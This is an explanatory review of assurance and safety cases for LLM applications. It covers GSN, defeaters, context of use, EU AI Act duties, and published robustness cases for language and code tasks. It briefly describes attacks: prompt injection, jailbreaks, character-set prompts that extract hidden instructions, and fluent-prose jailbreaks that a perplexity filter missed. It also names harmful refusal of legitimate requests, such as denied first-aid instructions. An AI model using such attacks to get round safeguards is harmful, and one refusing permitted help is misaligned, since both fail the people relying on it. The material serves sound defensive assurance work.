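# Assurance cases for large language model applications: how hazards, evidence and arguments differ by context of use

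## Assurance cases and why LLM applications are hard to assure

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case; security and fairness cases have the same form. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms write safety cases to persuade regulators and themselves that a system is safe enough to run. Companies and public bodies now need similar arguments for applications that use large language models (LLMs). These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to produce new text. An LLM can answer passengers' questions at an airport, write software, draft a doctor's notes or help officials assess bids for a public contract. What counts as good evidence differs greatly between these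 uses.

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace their spread to other industries after later disasters. The railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The spread reflected a change in regulation, in which regulators stopped prescribing methods and set goals instead. The people who built and ran a system then had to argue that they had met those goals.

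The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt them largely because they look sensible.

### A small case in words

Every assurance case has a claim (the statement to be shown), evidence (the facts on which it rests) and an argument (the reasoning that connects them). Many authors draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a body of safety engineers in Britain. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that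 breaks a goal into smaller goals. A circle holds a solution, a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a goal applies, the assumptions the author leaves unproved and the justifications for the author's choices.

Take an invented chatbot that answers passengers' questions at an airport. Part of its case might run as follows:

- Goal 1: The chatbot is acceptably safe for answering passengers' questions about food and services in the terminal.
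- Context: Members of the public use it on their phones, and no member of staff reads the replies first.
- Strategy: Argue over each hazard that the designers identified.
- Goal 2: The chatbot does not describe a dish as free of an allergen that the dish contains. Evidence: results from 400 test questions, with every reply compared against the restaurants' ingredient lists.
- Goal 3: The chatbot gives the emergency number to anyone who reports a medical emergency. Evidence: records of a test with scripted emergency messages.
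- Defeater: Staff wrote the 400 questions in full English sentences, whereas passengers type fragments in a dozen languages.

Goals 2 and 3 establish Goal 1 only if the designers found all the credible hazards, and the author should state that assumption. As SCSC says, GSN documents an argument that somebody asserts but does not establish its truth. GSN is useful because it lets critics see where they can challenge the argument.

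A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the chatbot described a peanut sauce as nut-free. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as ingredient lists that were already out of date when the testers used them. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The complaint about full English sentences is of this kind, since the test results may be accurate and still reveal little about real passengers. SCSC cautions that reviewers easily challenge sound evidence when the fault lies in how the author uses it. The terms are not quite settled. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style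 of case, has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters and puts inadequate evidence under the latter.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim with an open defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it, until someone refutes the defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt. In the airport example, Goal 2 is unsupported and so is Goal 1 above it, but Goal 3 is still supported. Because this rule can tempt people to dismiss defeaters too easily, *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record of each defeater's rationale, assumptions and severity, so that a later reviewer can audit a dismissal.

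### Errors, hazards and harm

*Assurance 2.0* likens the search for defeaters in a case to the search for hazards in a system. A hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) give the example of a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate, which may harm the patient. A sticking valve is a possible cause of this hazard.

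In an LLM application, a model error can take the place of the valve. Suppose the airport chatbot wrongly says that a satay contains no nuts. The wrong reply is the error, the hazard is that a passenger with an allergy is falsely reassured and about to order, and the harm is the allergic reaction. Errors and hazards can occur separately. If a filter blocks the reply, there is an error but no hazard. If the restaurant changed its recipe without updating its list, the chatbot may repeat the list accurately and the passenger faces the same hazard, although the model made no mistake. Measuring the model's accuracy would count the blocked reply as an error but miss the hazard from the outdated list. Car engineers have met a related problem with automated driving. McDermid and colleagues describe how these engineers, whose older practice looked mainly for failures, came to ask whether a system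 is safe even when it operates as intended.

The case therefore has to cover more than the model. An LLM application also includes instructions, data, tools, users, surrounding procedures, and guardrails, which are mechanisms that stop harmful input or output. For example, AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes the AskMax chatbot at Changi Airport in Singapore, in which the LLM is one of several modules. The LLM drafts replies to queries that the system has already validated, and another module then reviews each reply for appropriateness and compliance with content safety policies. Without that review, the same model would be part of a different application with different hazards.

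Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers but never certifies software separately, because the hazards lie in the environment in which the software acts. In their outline of traditional practice, engineers first describe the system's environment and purpose, then analyse the hazards, set safety requirements with acceptable failure rates, and check that the requirements address all the hazards. They then specify the system, build it, verify it against the requirements and bring the results together in an assurance case. The maker of a general-purpose model can hardly do the early steps because it does not know where the model will be used, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must do them. The later steps are difficult for everyone, because nobody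 yet understands a learned model well enough to show how it will behave in every circumstance.

### What older cases could take for granted

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why the traditional reasoning fits AI badly. Most of them work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They identify five things that older safety cases could usually rely on.

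LLM applications are hard to assure partly because their behaviour is hard to specify. The engineers of a flight controller write down what it must do and test it against that specification. An LLM is trained to predict the next piece of text, and its developers discover afterwards what it can do. The deployer, the organisation that puts the application to use and is responsible for it, may be able to specify what a filter must block, but would struggle to describe what every good reply looks like.

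Older assurance cases also started from a list of hazards and their causes. Fault tree analysis starts with a known hazard and identifies the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with the known ways each component can fail and traces their effects on the system. Both methods depend on knowing the failure modes, but some LLM failure modes are discovered only in realistic testing or later. Lee and colleagues mention one such failure mode, prompt injection, in which text in the input overrides the application's instructions.

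LLM applications are also hard to assure because the same input can produce different outputs. They usually choose among likely words partly at random, and a reworded question, a different retrieved document or a new tool can also change the reply. Passing a test once therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will pass it again. Each result is a sample, and whoever writes the assurance case has to argue from these samples to the whole range of use.

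Traditional assurance cases also cover systems with a fixed configuration, such as aircraft software, which is frozen after certification. But an LLM deployer often rents its model from a supplier who can change it without notice. The evidence in the assurance case may then describe a model the application no longer uses.

The fifth is a known right answer. A pump's dose rate is either correct or incorrect, but experts disagree about what is correct for many LLM outputs, and the human or automated practice used for comparison may never have been certified itself. Lee and colleagues observe that the argument then shifts from "this is safe" to "this is no worse than what we had", or relies on proxies such as expert consensus.

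The five do not affect every application equally. Generated code can sometimes be tested against a precise specification, and a reviewer can compare a clinical note with the consultation it records. Neither kind of check is available for a score given to a bid in a public tender.

Lee and colleagues caution against overstating the contrast with older engineering. Traditional cases already dealt with probability, partial observation, gradual drift in operation and humans in the control loop. Bloomfield and Rushby's outline includes failure rates in the safety requirements and treats the people who interact with an aircraft as part of its environment. The older industries also never had a complete list of hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes that involved MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute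 all failures of modern aircraft to such gaps in the requirements and the analysis behind them, and none to a failure to verify the software against its requirements. Safety cases were also always meant to cover more than one point in time. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that a proper one runs from the start of development to decommissioning, and they criticise much recent work on advanced AI for arguing only from tests at the point of release.

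Earlier systems also involved uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues say LLM applications differ in where and when it arises. The missing specification and the supplier's unannounced updates seem to be the clearest departures from earlier practice. Randomness and fallible users seem the least new, and methods for handling both already exist.

### Forms of argument

From a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues built a taxonomy of the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in safety cases for AI. Some claims assert safety outright, or relative to another system. Others hold only within limits, such as text input from internal sources and use by authorised employees. A third group rests on what the system cannot do, for example connect to the internet. The evidence may come from tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal methods, records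 of operation, or analysis of the model's internal workings. Six forms of argument matter most for LLM applications:

- Layered protection: several safeguards stand between an error and the harm, so that if the chatbot's filter misses a wrong reply about nuts, the label on the menu may still catch it.
- Threshold: the estimated risk lies below a limit, the acceptance criterion, that someone fixed before the test.
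- Comparison: the application does no worse than a comparator, such as the staff at the information desk.
- Formal proof: a mathematical derivation shows that a program meets a precise specification for every input the proof covers.
- Inability: the model cannot cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, whatever its users attempt.
- Conformance: the developer followed a recognised standard, and the case infers acceptable safety from that.

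The taxonomy's categories overlap on purpose. For instance, following a guideline appears as both a risk-based argument and a normative one. The taxonomy is therefore more useful for working out what a given claim requires than for classifying finished cases. An argument can also take a recognised form and still be weak. One of the taxonomy's examples infers that a new LLM is safe because it equals or beats ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks, without considering whether those models were safe enough for the use in question.

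### Joining the model to its setting

Evidence about a model and evidence about its context of use tend to come from different organisations. Habli and colleagues at the University of York developed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument to join the two. Its top level is an ethics argument about whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among those affected. A system safety argument supports it by addressing the hazards of the whole system, both inside and outside its intended operating conditions. The next level down contains arguments about the models. One type covers models trained and tested for a specific purpose, and another covers the capabilities, guardrails and test results of general-purpose models such as LLMs. The two types can be linked when a specific function builds on a general model.

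A treatment recommender for sepsis, which learned by trial and reward and is not an LLM, shows how the levels connect. Clinicians knew that a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure the patient, so the York researchers counted large changes between consecutive doses. These large changes made up 3% of dose changes under the clinicians' own decisions and 35% under the system's recommendations. The researchers then altered the training to penalise them, and the system's figure fell to 8%. They had turned a clinical hazard into a measurable requirement on the model that a reviewer could check. This was possible because they could retrain the model. A deployer who rents a closed LLM generally cannot change its training in this way, and *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) extends the scheme with such deployers in mind.

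For LLMs the scheme remains mostly a plan. The only worked LLM example in Habli and colleagues' paper is a pre-release test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which involved no deployed application, and the paper ends by saying that case studies are urgently needed. Few assurance cases for LLM applications have been published, and many of those are illustrations that were not written to support an actual deployment decision. In a 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues describe the existing cases for the most advanced models as theoretical "sketches". Lee and colleagues, whose literature search ended in August 2025, judge the whole field of AI safety cases to be "at a formative stage". Many of the cases they reviewed rest on the claim that the system is no worse than a baseline, without defining how safe the baseline is, and at most a tenth of the studies tie their claims to monitoring after deployment.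 They add a case study of their own, on a government system that evaluates tenders.

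## Context of use: what must be fixed before a safety claim can be judged

A safety case covers one application in one operating environment, according to a British defence standard that Habli and colleagues quote. The engineers of an aircraft part usually know the application and environment before they write the argument, but the maker of an LLM often knows neither. For example, nobody can judge the claim that a model gives safe advice about medicines until someone states who asks, who acts on the reply and what happens when it is wrong.

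The context of use is the set of facts about a deployment that determine what an error can lead to. Eight parts matter most for LLM applications:

- Task: what the application does, and with what material.
- Users and their vulnerability: who supplies the input, and how well they can spot a bad output. A pharmacist and a frightened parent may type the same question.
- Consumer of the output: the person or machine that acts on it. A doctor uses a note-taking tool, but a colleague may act on the note a month later.
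- Checks: whatever stands between the output and its effect, such as a filter, a reviewer or a software test, and how often it catches errors in ordinary working conditions.
- Permissions: what the application can do without asking anyone, for example read a record, send a message or place an order.
- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the effect, and how soon they would notice the need to.
- Scale: how many outputs the application produces, and how many people each one reaches. An error rate of one in 10,000 means about one error a year at 30 replies a day, and a hundred errors a day at a million.
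- Practice replaced: how people did the task before, and how often they got it wrong.

This is a working list and its parts overlap. Permission to send messages without review, for instance, is also a missing check.

Engineers and lawyers use several related terms that cover less than context of use. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use that the provider (roughly, the maker) intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The context of use is what actually happens at the deployer's premises, which differs from the intended purpose if, for example, nurses start using a meeting summariser for shift handovers. A threat model, a term from computer security, describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they are able to do. It leaves out people who might cause harm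 by accident, such as a tired clinician. An operating domain, a term from automated driving, lists the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. For an LLM, it might list the languages, subjects and document lengths the application has to handle. An application can stay within its operating domain and still become more dangerous, for example when the deployer removes the person who used to read its output.

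### One wrong sentence in four places

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually take methotrexate once a week, and those who take it daily by mistake can die. Suppose an LLM makes the same error in four applications, writing "Take 10 mg of methotrexate once a day" in each.

In a general chat, a patient who has lost her leaflet asks how to take her tablets. She is both the user and the consumer of the output, and nobody sees the reply before she does. If the reply is wrong, she may catch the error by checking the label on the box, or a pharmacist may catch it if she asks one. Otherwise she may notice nothing until she has symptoms. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how often the chatbot gives a dangerous dose when real patients ask in their own words, and of what they do after reading the answer. A high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of either, because those questions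 include relevant facts that patients often leave out.

The doctor said "once a week", but the tool wrote "once a day" in the clinical note. The doctor can check the note against a fresh memory of the consultation before signing it. If she misses the error, another doctor may copy the dose into a prescription, where the pharmacist or the prescribing software may still flag it. Her signature also gives later readers a reason to trust the dose, which the chatbot's reply did not have. The deployer needs to know how often notes contain a wrong dose and how many of those errors doctors catch at the end of a full clinic. England's clinical safety standards already require makers and health organisations to analyse hazards of this kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that one note in 500 has a wrong dose. If doctors catch four out of five of these errors, one signed note in 2,500 has a wrong dose.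 If they catch only one in five, the same model leaves a wrong dose in one signed note in 625.

A programmer at a firm that makes home tablet dispensers asks a coding assistant for a release schedule. The assistant writes the sentence as a comment above a line of code that sets the interval to 24 hours. Once the programmer accepts the code, perhaps nobody reads the comment again, and every dispenser that installs the update follows the 24-hour interval. But this application can also have the strongest check, because the firm can specify that the dispenser never releases a second dose of methotrexate within 168 hours. Its engineers can then test the finished program against that rule or even prove that it complies. For this hazard, the safety claim then depends on whether the specification is right and whether the engineers checked the version that the firm shipped, and hardly at all on the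 assistant's error rate.

An official uses LLM summaries when scoring bids to supply a hospital with an electronic drug guide. One bid correctly gives a drug's dose as weekly, but the summary gives it as "once a day". The official marks the guide down as dangerous, and a sound supplier loses the contract. The immediate harm is unfairness to a bidder, so the main claim of the assurance case may have to be about fairness. The official could catch the error by opening the original bid, and the bidder could catch it later if the hospital gives reasons for its decision. Useful evidence would compare the scores officials give with and without the summaries.

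A test of how often the model gets doses wrong would be relevant to all four assurance cases. It comes closest to measuring the hazard in the chat, where the reply reaches the patient with few safeguards in between.

### How European law attaches duties to a use

The EU AI Act's requirements also depend on use. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline last updated in October 2026). Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws cover and that needs a third-party assessment. Medical devices can qualify this way. With some exceptions, a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services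 and justice.

In the methotrexate example, an application's legal category does not closely match its danger. An LLM inside the dispenser that worked out the doses would probably be a safety component of a medical device. A coding assistant that helped to write the dispenser's program is not a component of the dispenser, and a fixed schedule does not seem to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so the error would have to be handled under other product law. The note-taking tool's status depends largely on whether its maker sells it for a medical purpose. Public procurement is not among the eight areas, so the tender summary is not high-risk on that ground. The general chatbot's status depends on how its maker describes and markets it.

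The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement cannot take a listed use out of the high-risk class, although high-risk systems must have it. The legal classification therefore leaves out one of the facts that most affect the hazard, so a deployer cannot treat it as a hazard analysis.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no figure for "appropriate". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is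 important for assessing compliance as well as for classification. An argument about Article 15 therefore also has to specify the context of use before anyone can judge it.

Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3 defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system may have led to the outcome directly or indirectly, so a wrong note that misled a prescriber could count. A wrong dose that the pharmacist caught would not count because it harmed no one, so the reports will provide little evidence of how often errors occur or how often checks stop them. Another law firm, Jones Walker, gives the deadlines as two to fifteen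 days, depending on the severity and type of incident. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law governs the reporting of deaths and injuries.

Most of this does not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the wording of Articles 15 and 73. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to products, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies them is postponed. On a plain reading, providers therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly,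 except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A deployer can also become the provider under the law, for example when a hospital changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose assistant in a way that makes it high-risk. The European Union's amendment to the Act specifies that the original provider must then give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

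The duties on general-purpose models are separate and have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to effects that can spread at scale, must also evaluate those models and report serious incidents under a different article. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment under which these developers assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring systemic risk. A developer can meet all these duties without knowing that a hospital uses its model to write notes, so its compliance provides little evidence about whether a note will contain the wrong dose.

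### From a description of use to a list of risks

Once the context is fixed, someone has to work out what can go wrong in it. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) observe in *LITMUS* that catalogues of AI risks leave this step to undocumented expert judgement. Their software, developed at IBM Research, takes a written description of a use and produces a "risk card" that lists relevant risks, with documents for and against each.

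The software starts with one of 24 types of risk from a catalogue compiled at MIT, such as "false or misleading information", and forms the claim that this is a risk in the described use. An LLM splits the claim into smaller claims about parts of the use. The software searches the web for evidence on each smaller claim and uses it to estimate the probability that the smaller claim is true. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the risk counts as relevant. The paper's abstract also describes a tailored dataset for each use, but the experiments test only the search for evidence about risks.

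For the main test, the researchers took 200 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and had an LLM rewrite each as a description of a planned use in which nothing had yet gone wrong. They also had ChatGPT write 120 pairs of a use and an unrelated risk. They gave each pair to LITMUS and to GPT-OSS-120B, an open LLM, once as "this is a risk" and once as "this is not a risk".

| Wording | System | Real risks found (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
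|---|---|---|---|
| "is a risk" | LITMUS | 196 | 33 |
| "is a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 32 |
| "is not a risk" | LITMUS | 177 | 11 |
| "is not a risk" | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 55 |

LITMUS had an F1 score of 0.91 with both wordings, a measure that combines missed risks and false alarms. With the positive wording, it did no better than the plain LLM and raised a false alarm on more than a quarter of the deliberately unrelated pairs. It outperformed the LLM with the negative wording, where the LLM still tended to flag risks everywhere. LITMUS's missed risks rose from 4 to 23 when the wording changed, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not sensitive to how the claim is worded. Its clearer benefit is in its sources. The researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B and found fewer than one in five fully correct, whereas LITMUS links to pages it has retrieved. It does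 not rate how trustworthy those pages are.

One of LITMUS's mistakes shows why context matters. The property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after its price forecasts proved inaccurate. The researchers had an LLM rewrite the incident as an anonymised description of the AI tasks alone. Given only this description of a model that forecasts house prices, LITMUS found research on accurate models of the same kind and concluded that the evidence contradicted the risk. Such a description can omit who acts on a forecast and how much money depends on it, the facts that made Zillow's errors so costly.

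Even a correct card establishes only that a risk is relevant. In one example, the card for a system that analyses data on vehicle fleets lists exposure to toxic content, with a "probability" of 0.98. The evidence is a general statement that training data from public websites is likely to contain such content. The figure describes how well the retrieved text supports the claim, not how often a fleet manager will see anything offensive. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates neither. They also warn that few documents exist about new hazards, and that LITMUS gives the same verdict when it finds no evidence as when the evidence contradicts a risk. In the methotrexate example, LITMUS would probably list false information as relevant to both the chatbot and the note-taking tool.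 That would be a reasonable starting point for a hazard analysis, but the deployer would still have to measure how often a wrong dose gets through.

### How narrow a context may be

A deployer can make almost any safety claim easy to support by narrowing the context. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives correct dosing information to registered pharmacists who ask about fifty common drugs and check every reply in a reference book. The company could test that claim thoroughly. But if patients can use the same chatbot, the claim may be true and still cover few of the people at risk.

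Habli and colleagues note that studies with a narrow focus can provide stronger and more detailed evidence, so a narrow scope is not a fault in itself. It becomes a problem when the stated boundary is not enforced in practice, and the usual reply is that the case must also cover foreseeable misuse. Article 3 defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Such misuse need not be malicious. For example, a patient might borrow a pharmacist's login, or a prescribing program might read doses from notes written for human readers.

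Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the supplier presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote it. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, as amended that year, has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems meant for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the European Union's explanatory text, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. The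 provider therefore needs evidence of how its safeguards perform under misuse.

A safety claim has to limit the misuse it covers to what is reasonably foreseeable, because no evidence could support a claim about everything people might do. What counts as reasonably foreseeable is open to argument, but trial users' questions, complaints and incidents with similar products can help settle it. For each likely departure from the stated context, the deployer can either test the application under those conditions or block that use and test the block. The pharmacists' chatbot could require a professional login, and the company could measure how often other people get past it. If a trial showed that a fifth of the questions still came from patients, the company would have no evidence for a fifth of the actual use, however well the chatbot served pharmacists. People can also start using the application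 differently after approval than they did in the trial.

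## Two published cases compared: language tasks and code tasks

The methotrexate example suggested that an LLM needs different evidence when it writes prose for a reader than when it writes code for a machine. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024), from the Munich research institute fortiss and IBM Research Europe, is the most direct published comparison of the two. It uses GSN to present one assurance case for language tasks, such as writing or translating text, and another for code tasks, such as translating a program between programming languages.

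Both cases are about adversarial robustness, meaning that the application avoids unintended output even when the input is likely to cause it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues define an adversarial input as any input that may lead to output that the developer of the model or of the application did not intend. This is wider than the usual sense in security research, which assumes an attacker. An airport passenger who types a garbled question and gets a wrong answer about peanuts has, under this definition, entered an adversarial input by accident. The definition suits a safety case because the passenger is in the same danger whether or not anyone intended harm. It also makes a claim of robustness much harder to support, since almost any mistake by the model counts as a failure.

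### The case for language tasks

The top goal is that the application handles a variety of language tasks robustly. The strategy is to divide the argument by common patterns of adversarial prompts. One subgoal covers attacks that people write by hand, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The other covers attacks that a program generates.

Each subgoal has its own guardrails. The developers counter handwritten attacks by filtering out sets of characters and sequences that attackers could exploit. For generated attacks, they use a perplexity filter, which blocks text that is highly improbable according to a language model, and a paraphrasing filter, which rewords suspicious input before it reaches the model.

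The case also contains counterclaims, which are defeaters in the form of opposing claims. One is that prompts in certain character sets can make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Another is that attackers may still work backwards from an unwanted output to an input that produces it, a weakness Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect to remain.

Part of the case describes how the argument changes over time. A developer installs a guardrail based on a best guess, someone finds a weakness in it, and the weakness is added to the case as a counterclaim that the next version must address. If only retraining would fix the problem and the deployer cannot retrain the model, the deployer restricts what users may enter until there is a better solution.

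In the companion paper *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) suggest that an engineer first block the characters described as risky in published reports, then adjust the filter after experiments with harmless and adversarial prompts, and later retrain the model. Blocking characters is quick but can exclude legitimate users. An airport chatbot that rejected Chinese characters might be harder to attack, but many passengers could no longer use it. The main paper leaves open whether wrongly refusing a legitimate question counts as unintended output, and gives the example of someone performing first aid who is denied CPR instructions. A safety case has to account for such refusals wherever they can lead to harm.

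The weakest step in the language case is the inference from resisting common attack patterns to being robust in general. Perfect results for every filter would show only that the application resists the patterns the developers tried. Newer attacks have already exposed this gap. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks written in ordinary, fluent prose, and the filter flagged none of 3,000 records. The filter's inventors had stated this limit.

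### The case for code tasks

The top goal is again robustness to adversarial attacks, and the goal below it extends the claim to every programming language the application supports. The strategy is to divide the possible weaknesses by programming context and give each context its own guardrails. Some of the evidence comes from tests of whether the translated program keeps the structure and behaviour of the original. The rest comes from software libraries that search the translation for known weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which text a user types into a form runs as a database command. The main counterclaim is that adversaries may exploit changes of context or complicated edge cases that the guardrails do not cover.

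Software tests also let developers measure coverage, for example of translations from Python to C. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues propose using coverage to generate defeaters against older guardrails and to retire any that are no longer needed. The language case has no equivalent, because nobody can list every way of phrasing a harmful request and count how many a filter catches.

The two cases diverge mainly because the harm occurs at different points. A derogatory remark can hurt whoever reads it, and instructions for a dangerous activity are a hazard as soon as the wrong person has them. Code mostly does harm when someone runs it. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues therefore separate three kinds of problem code:

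- Harmful working code does damage when it runs as designed.
- Vulnerable working code does its job but contains a weakness that someone could exploit.
- Non-functional code does not work.

Vulnerable or non-functional code causes harm only if the user uses it, so there is time to test, scan or review it first. Harmful working code is closer to dangerous instructions, so the application has to block it before the user receives it.

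The three kinds leave out an important one, code that runs correctly but does the wrong thing. The tablet dispenser program that releases methotrexate every 24 hours instead of every 168 runs without errors, has no security weakness and was not written to hurt anyone, yet it could kill a patient. The tests in the code case can still catch such an error in a translation, because the original program serves as the specification. A test that compares the two programs' intervals will fail. A program written from an English request has no original to compare it with, so part of the code case's strength comes from using translation as the task.

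Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues attribute the advantage to the "more deterministic nature of computer languages". The LLM may still produce a different translation each time. But most finished programs do the same thing whenever they get the same input, so a test result stays valid for the program the developers tested.

### A factorial from C++ to Python

The companion paper applies the code argument to a toy example in which the LLM translates a factorial function from C++ to Python. The case makes claims about three guardrails. A perplexity filter examines the request, and code analysis then examines the translation for injected commands and for missing checks on user input.

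The perplexity filter helps little when a user pastes in a flawed program without meaning harm, because the input is ordinary code that the filter is unlikely to flag. Code analysis examines the translated program, so it can find the flaw whatever the user intended. The assurance case therefore depends less on evidence of how well the application recognises bad requests and more on evidence about the program it produces.

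A factorial function illustrates what the developers would have to establish. In C++, the function declares that it takes a whole number, and the compiler rejects a call that passes text. Python does not normally enforce this, so a line-by-line translation loses a safeguard even though every step of the calculation is the same. If the function counts down and stops only at zero, entering −1 will make it run until it crashes. The case includes this type of problem as a counterclaim that people who use the function may enter wrong or deliberately manipulated values. The proposed answer is to return the translation with a warning, an input check and suitable error messages. If the analysis finds malicious code, the application withholds the translation.

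Even here, "the same behaviour" needs a definition. The factorial of 13 is 6,227,020,800, which is too large for the usual 32-bit integer in C++ but not for an integer in Python. A test that compares the two programs will show a difference at 13, while the Python version will pass a test against the mathematical definition. Someone has to decide which test matches what the user wants.

Preserving behaviour can also conflict with removing weaknesses. If the original program is open to SQL injection, a faithful translation will be too. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues deal with this by warning the user, who then decides what to do. A programmer who pastes the code without reading the warning gets no protection, so the case would also need evidence that programmers act on such warnings.

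Later measurements support the move away from filtering requests. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models, which are trained to flag harmful content, on requests for insecure code. The larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 6% of these requests, and a text moderation service flagged none. A smaller version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 46%, but its false alarm rate was also 46%, so its flags did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail flagged 31% when it saw only the request and 71% when it also saw the model's reply, but its false alarm rate rose from 28% to 60%. Showing the output to a text filter therefore does not seem to replace analysing the code.

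### Five layers of guardrails and a sixth above them

The simplest LLM application needs only an interface and a model. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues argue that a robust one needs more, and they identify five layers where developers can put guardrails:

- Interface: access controls, limits on input length, and warnings that deter or inform users before they submit anything.
- Input detection: filters, system instructions and classifiers that deal with a prompt before it reaches the model.
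- Model: training that makes the model itself less likely to produce harmful output.
- Output detection: keyword filters, human reviewers or an LLM judge that examine the output before the user sees it.
- Downstream use: confidence levels, tools for checking the output, and sandboxes, which are closed environments where code can run without affecting anything else.

The language case relies mostly on input detection, while the code case relies more on output detection and downstream use, where tests and code analysis apply.

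A sixth layer, called reasoning and reporting, oversees the other five because Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed. They count any unintended output that reaches a user as an incident, and they treat the incident as serious if use of the output leads to the kinds of harm listed in the EU AI Act. Developers can't map every weakness in advance because they usually have limited access to the model and can't test every combination of inputs, outputs and later uses. For a tester, the application also changes when it remembers earlier turns of a conversation or is connected to new tools. The sixth layer therefore covers collecting users' reports, investigating incidents and tracking guardrail performance, with the assurance case as the central record.

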